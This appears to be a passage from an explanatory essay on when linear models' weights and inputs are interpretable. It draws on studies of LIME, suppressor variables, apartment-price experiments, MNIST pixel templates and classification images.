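The child-abuse project itself provides richer evidence, though less than one might expect. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. The model estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. It had 461 inputs and used lasso regression, a linear method that pushes many weights to zero during training. In the main study, 13 screeners worked through real, anonymised case descriptions paired with invented data.

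Some of the participants' difficulties came from the inputs. The model received a child's age both as a number and as yes-or-no inputs such as "child is less than 1 year old", so an explanation could show an age group contributing a lot and age itself contributing nothing. Participants also disliked statements marked "false" and wanted positive statements instead, such as "no perpetrator named".

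The counts Zytek and colleagues published only modestly support their later conclusion that the inputs were mostly to blame. When screeners explained what had made them trust the model less, 12 of their answers fitted the researchers' categories. Only two were about confusing information, while three complained that the model had ignored a key fact and three that the score seemed wrong. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the researchers' long experience with the staff and on individual comments. These are reasonable evidence that confusing inputs are a problem, but not that they are the biggest one.

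More recently, Rossberg and colleagues tried to measure understanding of inputs on a larger scale. They developed a questionnaire and gave it to 1,440 people, each of whom rated three inputs from medicine, lending or hiring. The answers fell into two groups, one about the input itself (for example, "I know what this feature measures") and one about its connection to the outcome. A statistical model that treated all the answers as measuring a single thing fitted the data much worse.

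This is good evidence that people distinguish the second definition from the fourth. The two are related, with correlations of roughly 0.5 for numerical inputs and 0.7 for categorical ones, so people who know what an input is also tend to think that it belongs in the model. But the second group of statements, which cover whether the input should be used, is important and has a fair influence, measures approval at least as much as understanding. A person could understand why a postcode helps to predict who will repay a mortgage and still answer that using it is unfair.

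The scores are also people's own ratings of how well they understand an input, and these can be surprising. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), reports ratings for inputs that predict whether someone smokes. People gave "hearing (right)" a fairly low score, although both words are simple. The researchers suspect the units were the problem.

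They then tested whether more understandable inputs produce better explanations. They built two models for each of two datasets, one about smokers and one about customers leaving a telephone company. The first model used the five most predictive inputs. The second used the five that people had rated easiest to understand among the eight or nine most predictive. In the smoking data, this replaced two blood-test results with age and weight. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, but the explanations listed influential inputs much as an explanation of a linear rule would.

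Choosing understandable inputs over the most predictive ones barely affected accuracy. On the smoking data, for example, balanced accuracy, which averages the results for smokers and non-smokers, was 75.5% with the understandable inputs and 75.4% with the most predictive ones. A forest using all 24 inputs had reached about 83%, so keeping the explanations short reduced accuracy substantially, even though making them understandable did not.

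When 59 people rated explanations one at a time, those with understandable inputs scored about the same as the others. On a scale from 10 to 50, they led by 1.03 points for the telephone data and 0.08 for the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They picked the one with understandable inputs 185 times out of 300 for the telephone data and 200 out of 300 for the smoking data. So people prefer understandable inputs when they can compare, but nobody checked whether those inputs helped them predict the model's decisions or find its mistakes.

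*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test closer to this. In the test, 32 people used descriptions of features to try to distinguish early examples from late ones in an AI system's training. Most of the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in activations, improved people's accuracy. Only one of the descriptions proposed by a language model did. Evidently, a description can be in fluent English and still not help people do the task, and a questionnaire about how well they understood it might not reveal this.

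### Different readers

Whether an input refers to something a person can reason about depends partly on the person. Zytek and colleagues worked with experts in five fields, who wanted quite different things.

Security analysts were looking for infected computers that contact their attackers through automatically generated web addresses. The model's inputs were summaries, such as the number of failed requests a computer had made. The analysts found the original logs more useful because they needed to investigate the addresses a computer had tried to reach.

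Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports that six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, also preferred to see the original data. Their models predicted complications after heart surgery from inputs such as average heart rate. An average can hide a brief but dangerous change, and the clinicians wanted to spot such anomalies.

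Researchers who study online courses preferred to combine details like the number of forum posts into broader inputs such as "participation". Satellite engineers wanted their software, which filled gaps in the data with estimated values, to mark which values were real.

An input that is good for one purpose may be poor for another, even within one group. "Participation" gives a teacher a quick picture of a class, but a student who wants to dispute their score needs to know whether it counts forum posts or hours of video.

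Inputs that suit the reader can also suit the model. Zytek told Zewe that when the team retrained the child-abuse model using only inputs that met their definitions of interpretability, the loss of performance was "almost negligible". This agrees with the results for smokers and telephone customers. But all three models used tables of facts that people had already named, so they are weak evidence about images or text.

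### Are raw inputs more meaningful?

Lipton defends deep neural networks on the grounds that they usually receive raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs are at least "intuitively meaningful", unlike the heavily engineered inputs that linear models often need. He cites his earlier research on medical records, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

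The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* takes almost the opposite view of images, arguing that single pixels give no useful clue to a model's decision and that raw values in general may tell people little.

Both positions are reasonable because they rely on different definitions. Lipton's requires that a person can tell what the input is, while the review's requires that a person can tell what it has to do with the answer. A pixel meets the first three criteria. It can be described plainly, as in "the amount of red in the top left corner", it measures something real, and it is raw data, so nobody needs to recompute it. It fails only the fourth, since no one can see why the amount of red in one corner should make a picture a cat.

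Inputs can also be meaningful together without being meaningful individually, like the pixels of a photograph. Lipton's definition of decomposability requires inputs to be *individually* interpretable, because a linear rule gives each one its own weight. The clinicians' inputs meet this requirement more easily, since a single heart-rate reading makes sense on its own and a doctor knows why it matters.

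The review warns that common ways of preparing data can change an input's units and therefore its meaning, so it does not always favour engineered inputs either. Whether an input is raw or engineered does not reliably indicate whether a person will understand it.

### Explaining a rule with inputs it does not receive

The inputs a person reads don't have to be the ones the rule uses. A developer can leave the rule as it is and translate its inputs for the reader.

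Some translations are exact. In the forest data, the model receives a standardised elevation, the height of a patch minus the average height, divided by a measure of spread. A patch at 3,179 metres has a value of 0.784. The published values imply an average of about 2,960 metres and a spread of about 280. A weight of 1.4 on the standardised number is the same as a weight of 1.4 ÷ 280 = 0.005 per metre, if the threshold also rises by about 14.8 to account for no longer subtracting the average. Every decision stays the same, and a forester can now read the weight.

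Zytek and colleagues made a similar change for the screeners, merging related yes-or-no inputs into a single category and adding up their contributions. When one fact determines all the merged inputs, as a child's age determines every age-group input, a reader who knows that fact loses no information by seeing only the sum.

Merging unrelated inputs is riskier. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts higher rates of reoffending for Black people. A developer could hide the effect of race by adding it to a broad category called "socioeconomic factors." Even if the category's total contribution were correct, a reader couldn't tell from it how race affects the prediction.

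Many models receive inputs that nobody knows how to translate exactly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that avoids translating the inputs. It explains one decision at a time, using a list of things people can recognise. For text, the list records which words are present, and for an image, which patches of similar pixels are visible. The model itself may receive token embeddings or pixels.

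To explain a decision about a text, LIME makes many copies of it with random words removed, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear rule that predicts the model's output from the words that remain. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy in the form the model receives, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which words are present or absent. The model's output is f(z), and the linear rule's prediction is g(z′). The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so the rule has to be most accurate near the case it explains. LIME also limits the number of words that can have a weight, to keep the rule short.

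Suppose the clinic's software uses the unreadable rule 2u − v > 2.5, and a patient with a fever and a cough wants an explanation. LIME could remove one or both symptoms, convert each result to u and v, and run the rule. Only the patient with both symptoms gets a referral. LIME would then fit a linear rule to these results. If it counts all four combinations equally and its rule has no constant term, fever and cough each get a weight of one third. These weights correctly show the patient that both symptoms mattered equally.

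For a patient with only a cough, removing the cough doesn't change the output, so LIME gives it a weight of 0. The clinic's original rule gives cough a weight of 1 for every patient, and the software's rule has no weight for cough at all. LIME's weights are useful to the two patients, but they belong to two new rules, each describing how the software behaves near one case. They don't make the rule over u and v any easier to read.

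Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may need different input variables from the model's own, and they require it to be faithful only near the one case it explains. Such an explanation can still expose a serious fault in the model. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

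The choice of list also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" if they have a sepia tint. Greying out a patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so no set of patches can explain the label. The researchers suggest telling users how well the linear rule fits the altered copies. Users who saw a poor fit would at least know not to rely on the explanation, but they wouldn't learn that the model was responding to the tint.

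## Why meaningful inputs are not enough

A person can know exactly what every input to a linear rule stands for and still draw false conclusions from its weights. The clearest case is a rule that relies on an input that carries no information about the answer.

### Weight on an uninformative input

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recording in which a researcher wants to detect a brain signal, s, using two sensors. One sensor picks up s mixed with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only d.

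x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose that s and d are independent, and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average.) The weights 1 and −1 then recover the signal exactly:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

A rule that fires when x₁ − x₂ > 0 is always right about whether the signal is positive. A rule that used only x₁ would be right 75% of the time if s and d both follow a normal distribution. So x₂ is very useful to the rule, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the signal.

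An input like x₂ is usually called a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. Someone who assumed that a larger weight means a sensor picks up more signal would wrongly conclude that these two sensors pick up equal amounts. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who makes this mistake when deciding where to cut and so removes the wrong tissue.

A suppressor's weight can be large and positive. In another of their examples, two groups of measurements have different averages in x₁ and the same average in x₂. The noise in x₁ tends to go up when the noise in x₂ goes down, so adding the two inputs cancels some of it. The best linear rule gives both inputs positive weights, and x₂'s weight is twice that of x₁. The rule's total has a correlation of 0.92 with the right answer, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

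Familiar inputs can be suppressors too. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need to subtract the part that age accounts for. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that people have the disease if their pressure is more than 20 above normal. The rule is then

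blood pressure − 0.5 × age > 120

The rule flags a 40-year-old whose pressure is above 140 and a 70-year-old whose pressure is above 155. If people's pressure varies around the normal level for their age in the same way at every age, the disease is equally common at every age. But a doctor who saw the negative weight on age might well conclude that older people get the disease less often.

In the pneumonia model, by contrast, asthma lowered the predicted risk because patients with asthma really did die less often. A doctor can't tell these two situations apart from the signs of the weights. A designer who insisted that every sign match expert opinion might even delete age from the blood-pressure rule and make it less accurate.

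### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between what they call an extraction filter and an activation pattern. The extraction filter is the set of weights, which specify how to combine the inputs to recover the signal. The activation pattern is how strongly the signal shows up in each input.

They prove that a filter and the data it runs on determine a unique pattern. (The proof assumes that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained in the inputs is uncorrelated with the filter's output.) For a rule with a single total, w·x, the pattern is

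a = Σw / Var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table that lists the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For each input, the formula gives its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total.

For the two sensors, x₁ has a variance of 2, because it is the sum of two independent quantities that each have a variance of 1. The variance of x₂ is 1. The sensors share only d, so their covariance is also 1. The total is s, with a variance of 1. This gives

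entry for x₁: (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

entry for x₂: (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal is in x₁ and not in x₂.

Nobody could work this out from the weights alone. If x₁ and x₂ were independent inputs, each with variance 1, the same weights would give a total with variance 2 and a pattern of (½, −½), so both inputs would be related to the total. Haufe and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine separate pieces of evidence in another. To know which is happening, a reader needs to know how the inputs vary together, and the inputs' names don't include this.

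The difference can be large. The 2013 paper reports a simulation with 100 artificial datasets, each containing readings from 64 sensors in a square grid. Since the researchers had created the signal, they knew which sensors contained it. They trained three versions of logistic regression to detect it. The correlation with the true map of the signal was between 0.44 and 0.76 for the weights and at least 0.96 for the patterns. Every version also put large weights on a corner of the grid where there was no signal. These weights were so stable from one dataset to the next that they would have been statistically significant.

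One version used a lasso penalty to keep the rule short, but a short rule can still contain suppressors, and this version's weights correlated at only 0.65 with the true map.

If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight sensors that pick up the other. A pattern also cannot replace the rule it came from. Using (1, 0) as the weights for the two sensors would give the rule x₁ > 0, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

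LIME's explanations also give weight to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate this with three inputs: s₁ + d, s₂ − d, and d alone. The right answer depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A good classifier uses the third input to remove d from the other two, so LIME gives the third input a high importance. Gjølbye and colleagues propose using training examples similar to the case being explained to convert LIME's weights into a pattern. In this example, the conversion reduces the third input's importance to almost zero. The method requires representative training data, which people affected by a decision rarely have.

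### What the weights still describe correctly

The weights are still not wrong. The sensor rule subtracts x₂, so if a technician adds 1 to the x₂ reading and leaves x₁ alone, the total falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues note that "misleading" weights do not indicate a badly fitted model, because the model cannot remove noise without them. The mistake is to treat a weight, which describes the rule, as a fact about the brain. Räz made the same distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand the world.

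The sensor rule is quite easy to read for someone who knows that x₂ records only the heartbeat. They can describe the whole rule as "take the first sensor's reading and subtract the heartbeat". Without that knowledge, they could not guess what the subtraction was for. Suppressors therefore don't contradict the claim that a readable rule needs meaningful inputs.

But a reader who asks what would change the decision can easily confuse facts about the rule with facts about the world. If the heart beats harder, so that d rises by 1, both sensor readings rise by 1 and the total stays the same. So "what happens if x₂ rises by 1?" has two correct answers, depending on whether someone edits the reading or the heartbeat itself changes. In the blood-pressure rule, adding ten years to the age lowers the total by 5 if pressure stays fixed. But a patient who actually ages ten years can expect their normal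 pressure to rise by 5, which leaves the total unchanged.

This matters for people who check rules for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. The model may be using the attribute as evidence about how well someone will work. Alternatively, another input may vary with the attribute for reasons unrelated to the job, and the weight may be there to cancel that variation. An auditor who knows perfectly well what "sex" means still can't tell from the weight which of these is true. (Researchers who train linear probes on a network's hidden activations face the same problem, with inputs that don't even have names.)

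### Weights that depend on the other inputs

A weight can change sign because somebody adds an input to the model or takes one out. Some invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people who got flu | 128 of 800 (16%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Younger people who got flu | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
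| Everyone who got flu | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people have a risk of flu 5 percentage points lower than unvaccinated people. But most of the vaccinated people are older, and older people get flu more often. A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +4 points. If the model also receives age group, the weight on vaccination becomes −5 points and the weight on being older is +15 points.

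The word "vaccinated" means the same thing in both models, and both weights are right. If all you know about someone is that they are vaccinated, their expected risk is higher than an unvaccinated person's. But the +4 doesn't show that the vaccine causes flu. Even the −5 measures the vaccine's effect only if the model omits no other difference between the groups, such as weak immunity.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used an eight-input model of apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, although buyers don't usually pay less for a bigger apartment. The number of rooms is correlated with floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, which were also inputs. If all the other inputs stay fixed, an extra room means dividing the same floor area into smaller rooms. The researchers worried that participants might have found this weight confusing or mistaken it for an error.

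### Weights in different units

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some of their participants the formula of the two-input apartment model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Among the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, floor area could change the predicted price more than bathrooms could, even though the weight on bathrooms was 350 times as large. The apartments had either one or two bathrooms, while their floor areas ranged from 532 to 1,530 square feet. Differences in bathrooms therefore changed the predicted price by at most $350,000, and differences in floor area changed it by up to $998,000.

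A common remedy is to multiply each weight by how much its input typically varies. This makes the weights comparable, but the scaled weights then depend on which cases are in the data. Among apartments with one bathroom, for instance, the number of bathrooms doesn't vary, so its scaled weight would be zero even though the formula is the same.

Patterns also depend on units, but they change in the opposite direction to weights. A square metre is about 10.8 square feet, so switching from square feet to square metres multiplies the weight on floor area by about 10.8 and divides its entry in the pattern by the same factor.

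### Too many inputs to hold in mind

Even if a reader understands every input and unit, a long rule may be too much to work through. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,000 people, using models that researchers typically regard as interpretable. Participants worked out either a model's prediction for a given input or what a known prediction would become after a small change to the input. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model increased. A linear rule with two inputs requires five operations: two multiplications, two additions (including the bias) and a comparison with zero. Each further input adds one multiplication and one addition, so a rule with eight inputs requires 17.

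In their first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of inputs and the visibility of the weights independently. They recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned about 250 to each of the four versions of the model and about 250 to no model. The two-input and eight-input models were about equally accurate. Everyone could see the same eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two.

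After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The table shows the average errors for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
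| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights reduced participants' guessing error by about a third for the two-input model but increased it for the eight-input model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had very similar results.

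Being able to anticipate the model didn't help people use it. Those who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden, and their price estimates were about equally good. Participants made much better estimates with any of the models than with none, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explaining an AI system's predictions to people also didn't improve their joint performance with it.

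Visible weights were a disadvantage on a real apartment in the test as well as on the invented three-bathroom one. The real apartment had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. People who could see the weights made larger errors on this apartment than people who could not, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

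Distraction is one plausible explanation. Another is that people who were good at guessing the model's prediction became attached to that high number. People who couldn't see the weights often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower guess.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step so that only distraction could affect the estimates. Some of its 800 participants received a warning about unusual layouts. Everyone used the two-input model, which priced the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.52 million. Without the warning, the average estimate was $1.43 million among people who saw the weights and $1.32 million among those who didn't. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups. This supports the distraction explanation, although attachment to a high guess may also have contributed in the earlier experiments.

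In the third experiment, 999 people estimated every apartment's price themselves before they saw the model. Visible weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

These participants were all members of the public doing a short online task, and the models predicted prices rather than making yes-or-no decisions. Experts with more time might do better. The researchers themselves found the model's weakness by reading its weights, then designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it.

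## Rules over raw pixels

A pixel in a black-and-white image measures the brightness at one place, which reveals almost nothing about what the image shows. If the middle pixel of a scanned digit is dark, the digit could still be a 1, a 3 or an 8.

Much of the research on this subject uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A linear rule over these images has 784 weights, one for each pixel. The 400th weight, for example, is the amount the rule adds for ink in row 15, column 8. Someone who had read the list of weights up to that point would still have no idea which digits the rule accepts.

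The same weights can be much easier to understand as a picture. Software puts the first 28 weights in the top row, the next 28 in the second row and so on, and colours positive weights differently from negative ones. This picture is called the rule's template, and it may look like a digit.

An invented example with nine pixels shows why. Suppose that each pixel is 1 if it contains ink and 0 if it is blank, and that a rule has to tell a vertical bar in the middle column from a horizontal bar in the middle row. These weights work, with a threshold of 0:

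0, 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0

Now put them where their pixels are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule adds the ink above and below the centre and subtracts the ink to either side. The vertical bar scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the horizontal bar scores −2. The centre has a weight of 0 because both bars cover it. This is obvious in the grid, though a patient reader could also work it out from the list.

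### A rule for 3s and 7s

People disagree about whether one particular template is readable. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got only 1.6% of them wrong. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), the same rule got 99% wrong. People can easily read digits altered this much.

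To raise the total as much as possible, one adds 0.25 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.25 from every pixel with a negative weight. (To lower it, one does the reverse.) If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total changes by

0.25 × 784 × m = 196m

No pixel has changed by more than a quarter of its range, but the total has moved by 196 times the average weight.

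The pattern of changes is a picture of the *signs* of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues described it as "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. They displayed the weights themselves, which form the template, in a separate picture and made no such comment about it. The two pictures can look very different because taking signs makes a weight of 0.0001 on a blank corner as prominent as a weight of 1 in the middle of a stroke.

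Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that people can interpret the pattern. They averaged all the 3s in the training data, averaged all the 7s, and subtracted one average from the other. The result looked much like the weights Goodfellow and colleagues had found, and like the weights of rules Tanay and Griffin trained themselves.

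This subtraction gives a linear rule of its own, which assigns each image to the closer of the two averages. Write p for the average 3 and q for the average 7. An image x is closer to p when

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² gives

2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|²

The weights are therefore the average 3 minus the average 7, multiplied by 2. The rule for the two bars has the same form, with one bar in place of each average. A reader can put such a rule into words: the image is a 3 if enough of its ink is where 3s have more ink than 7s.

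In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) also found "a clear interpretation", but said that using the signs of the weights partly hid it. The image of the signs has a speckled border about three to five pixels wide, where the actual weights are close to but not exactly zero.

They also measured how well a rule with a recognisable template performs:

| Rule | Errors on ordinary digits | Errors after changes of 0.25 |
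|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' rule | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7 | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same, after more training with a penalty on large weights | 4% | 59% |

The last rule's template shows both a 3 and a 7. Galloway and colleagues could make out something like a slightly rotated question mark in the template of Goodfellow and colleagues' more accurate rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different pictures, some showing the weights and others only their signs. The signs are hard to recognise, while whether the weights are recognisable depends on how the rule was trained. Tanay and Griffin tried seven strengths of penalty on large weights. Under the strongest penalty, the weights pointed about 4 degrees away from the difference between the averages. Under the weakest, they were about 83 degrees away and looked like random noise. The rule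 that did best on new digits was in between, and its template was still mostly broad, smooth areas.

Even a recognisable template can give a reader the wrong idea. The rule only adds up ink, so a faint grey spread over hundreds of pixels can count for as much as a dark stroke. A reader who understood the template as "more ink here than there" would be less surprised by the 99% error rate than one who saw a 3 in the weights and assumed that the rule detects the shape of a 3.

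Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear rule with many inputs is easy to fool because many tiny changes add up. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the total for an ordinary image also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged the digits to 200 by 200 pixels, the typical change per pixel needed to fool the rule stayed at about 0.16. The larger rule has 40,000 weights, and its template looks very similar to the smaller one's. People in the apartment experiments struggled with eight weights, so displaying weights as a picture evidently avoids the usual difficulty of reading long rules.

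### Weights that share a unit

*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* argues that linear models can be interpretable when their inputs all measure the same property, as pixels do. Every weight in a pixel template is an amount per unit of ink, so one colour scale is enough for the whole template. With mixed inputs, such as bathrooms and floor area, a larger weight may only reflect a different unit.

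The same work also questions whether a sum of such different quantities means anything. That seems too strict, since doctors can use a sleep apnoea score that adds points for age to points for blood pressure. But people read a template by comparing weights at a glance, and a shared unit makes that much easier.

In one experiment, Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel before training according to how much it varied. This standard way of preparing data means the pixels no longer share a unit. The new rule got only 1.2% of the digits wrong, the best result they report for this task. But when they converted its weights back into units of ink, a few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the template.

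To convert a weight back to the raw pixel's scale, we divide it by the pixel's spread, as with the forest elevation. Suppose a central pixel has a spread of 0.4 and an edge pixel, which is nearly always blank, has a spread of 0.001. A weight of 1 on each rescaled pixel becomes 2.5 for the central pixel and 1,000 for the edge pixel.

This odd-looking template is accurate, but Tanay and Griffin found that they could change the rule's answer by altering pixels that had nothing to do with the digit. Ordinary digits hardly ever have ink in those pixels, so the error rate doesn't reflect this weakness, though a person can see it in the picture.

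Correlated inputs cause difficulties even when they share a unit. Neighbouring pixels tend to be dark together, and *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* warns that this can make their weights misleading.

### Estimating the weights in a person's head

Scientists who study human vision routinely read pixel weights to learn which parts of an image people rely on. They can't look up these weights, so they estimate them from people's mistakes. The result is a *classification image*, a map of how much each pixel influences a person's answer. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) explains that these researchers often assume a linear rule because they want a model they can interpret.

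In a typical experiment, a person sees one of two pictures on each trial, covered in random noise like the snow on an untuned television, and says which picture it was. Sometimes the noise happens to make one picture look more like the other. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, describes how to estimate the weights by sorting the noise according to which picture appeared and which answer the person gave. With N₁₂ as the average noise on trials where the first picture appeared and the person answered "second", and so on, the map is

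C = (N₁₁ + N₂₁) − (N₁₂ + N₂₂)

If brightness at some pixel makes the person more likely to answer "first", the noise there will tend to be brighter on trials with that answer, and C will be positive there. At pixels the person ignores, the differences average out to roughly zero.

This design also avoids suppressor variables. If the experimenters generate the noise independently at every pixel with the same variance, the covariance matrix in Haufe and colleagues' formula multiplies every weight by that variance. The pattern is then proportional to the weights, so a pixel can't have a large value in one and zero in the other. If the noise at different pixels is correlated, researchers can multiply it by the inverse of its covariance matrix before averaging, as *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* does.

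Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000), in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, used the method to study an illusion. People who look at four suitably notched discs see a square with its corners on the discs, although nothing is drawn between them. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin. Three people judged which it was, in 10,000 trials for each version of the picture.

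The images had 10,000 pixels, so a list of weights would have been useless. The maps showed that people relied on the empty areas between the discs, where they saw the illusory edges. These areas contained only noise, so a simulated observer that made the best possible use of the image ignored them. When all four notches faced the same way and people no longer saw a square, they relied on the edges of a disc instead.

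Gold and colleagues also found that two of the three people relied mostly on the left side of the square, while the third used both sides. The proportion of correct answers would not have revealed this.

The method is useful in medicine, where doctors still make most diagnoses from scans by eye. *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis*, an article from the optics society SPIE, describes people looking for a faint blob in a noisy image. Choosing the image with the brighter centre gives the right answer in only six of the article's ten examples. Most people do better, probably because they compare the centre with its surroundings. In one person's map, the positive centre became narrower at low contrast, with some signs of negative weights around it. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* reports maps for simulated body scans. In one task,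 people gave positive weight to the area near a lesion's boundary and slightly negative weight to the area just outside it.

Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, says the technique is widely used and has produced findings about how people organise what they see and search for objects. But it recovers a person's weights without bias only if the person behaves like a linear rule with random error. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls this a strong assumption and warns that the map of weights may be distorted if the assumption is false.

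A map can also be recognisable without being a good guide to the rule. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied the method to computer classifiers, averaging the noise images that each classifier assigned to each digit. The maps for a convolutional network, which applies small sets of weights across the whole image, were very easy to recognise for the digits 0 to 7. The maps for a logistic regression didn't look like digits at all. But when Borji and Lin used the maps as templates to classify real digits, accuracy was 47.6% with the logistic regression's maps and 25.8% with the network's. People who judge a template by whether they recognise it may therefore prefer the less informative one.

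### Shuffling the pixels

A simple test distinguishes between what a reader learns from individual pixels and what they learn from the layout. The test is to apply the same random rearrangement of the 784 pixels to every image and train the rule again.

The earlier formula for a change of coordinates gives the result. A shuffle is multiplication by a matrix P that only reorders the list. Undoing a shuffle is the same as transposing P, so

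w′ = (Pᵀ)⁻¹w = Pw

The new weights are the old weights in the shuffled order, and every image gets the same total as before. Ordinary logistic regression will find these new weights because neither its measure of error nor the usual penalty on large weights depends on the order of the inputs. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls methods with this property permutation invariant. The retrained rule is just as accurate, apart from small chance differences in training.

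The template for the two bars might become:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The shuffled vertical and horizontal bars still score 2 and −2, but nobody would see bars in this grid. With 784 weights, the picture looks like noise.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran this test on two kinds of neural network. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, so a shuffle should make no difference. A convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels being neighbours. Their accuracy was:

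| Images | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Clothing | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Colour photographs | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The convolutional network needs the layout, as a human reader does. *Position* (2025) reports a similar loss for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its error on digits rose from 2.2% to 6.0% when all images were shuffled the same way, and to 46% when each image had its own random shuffle, so that a given input no longer stood for the same place in every image.

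The structure that people see in templates is at least partly real. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) examined linear classifiers trained on digits, letters and clothing, using a numerical measure of how their large weights are arranged. Randomly shuffling the trained weights changed the measure greatly. Classifiers trained on the same images also tended to have their large weights in the same places.

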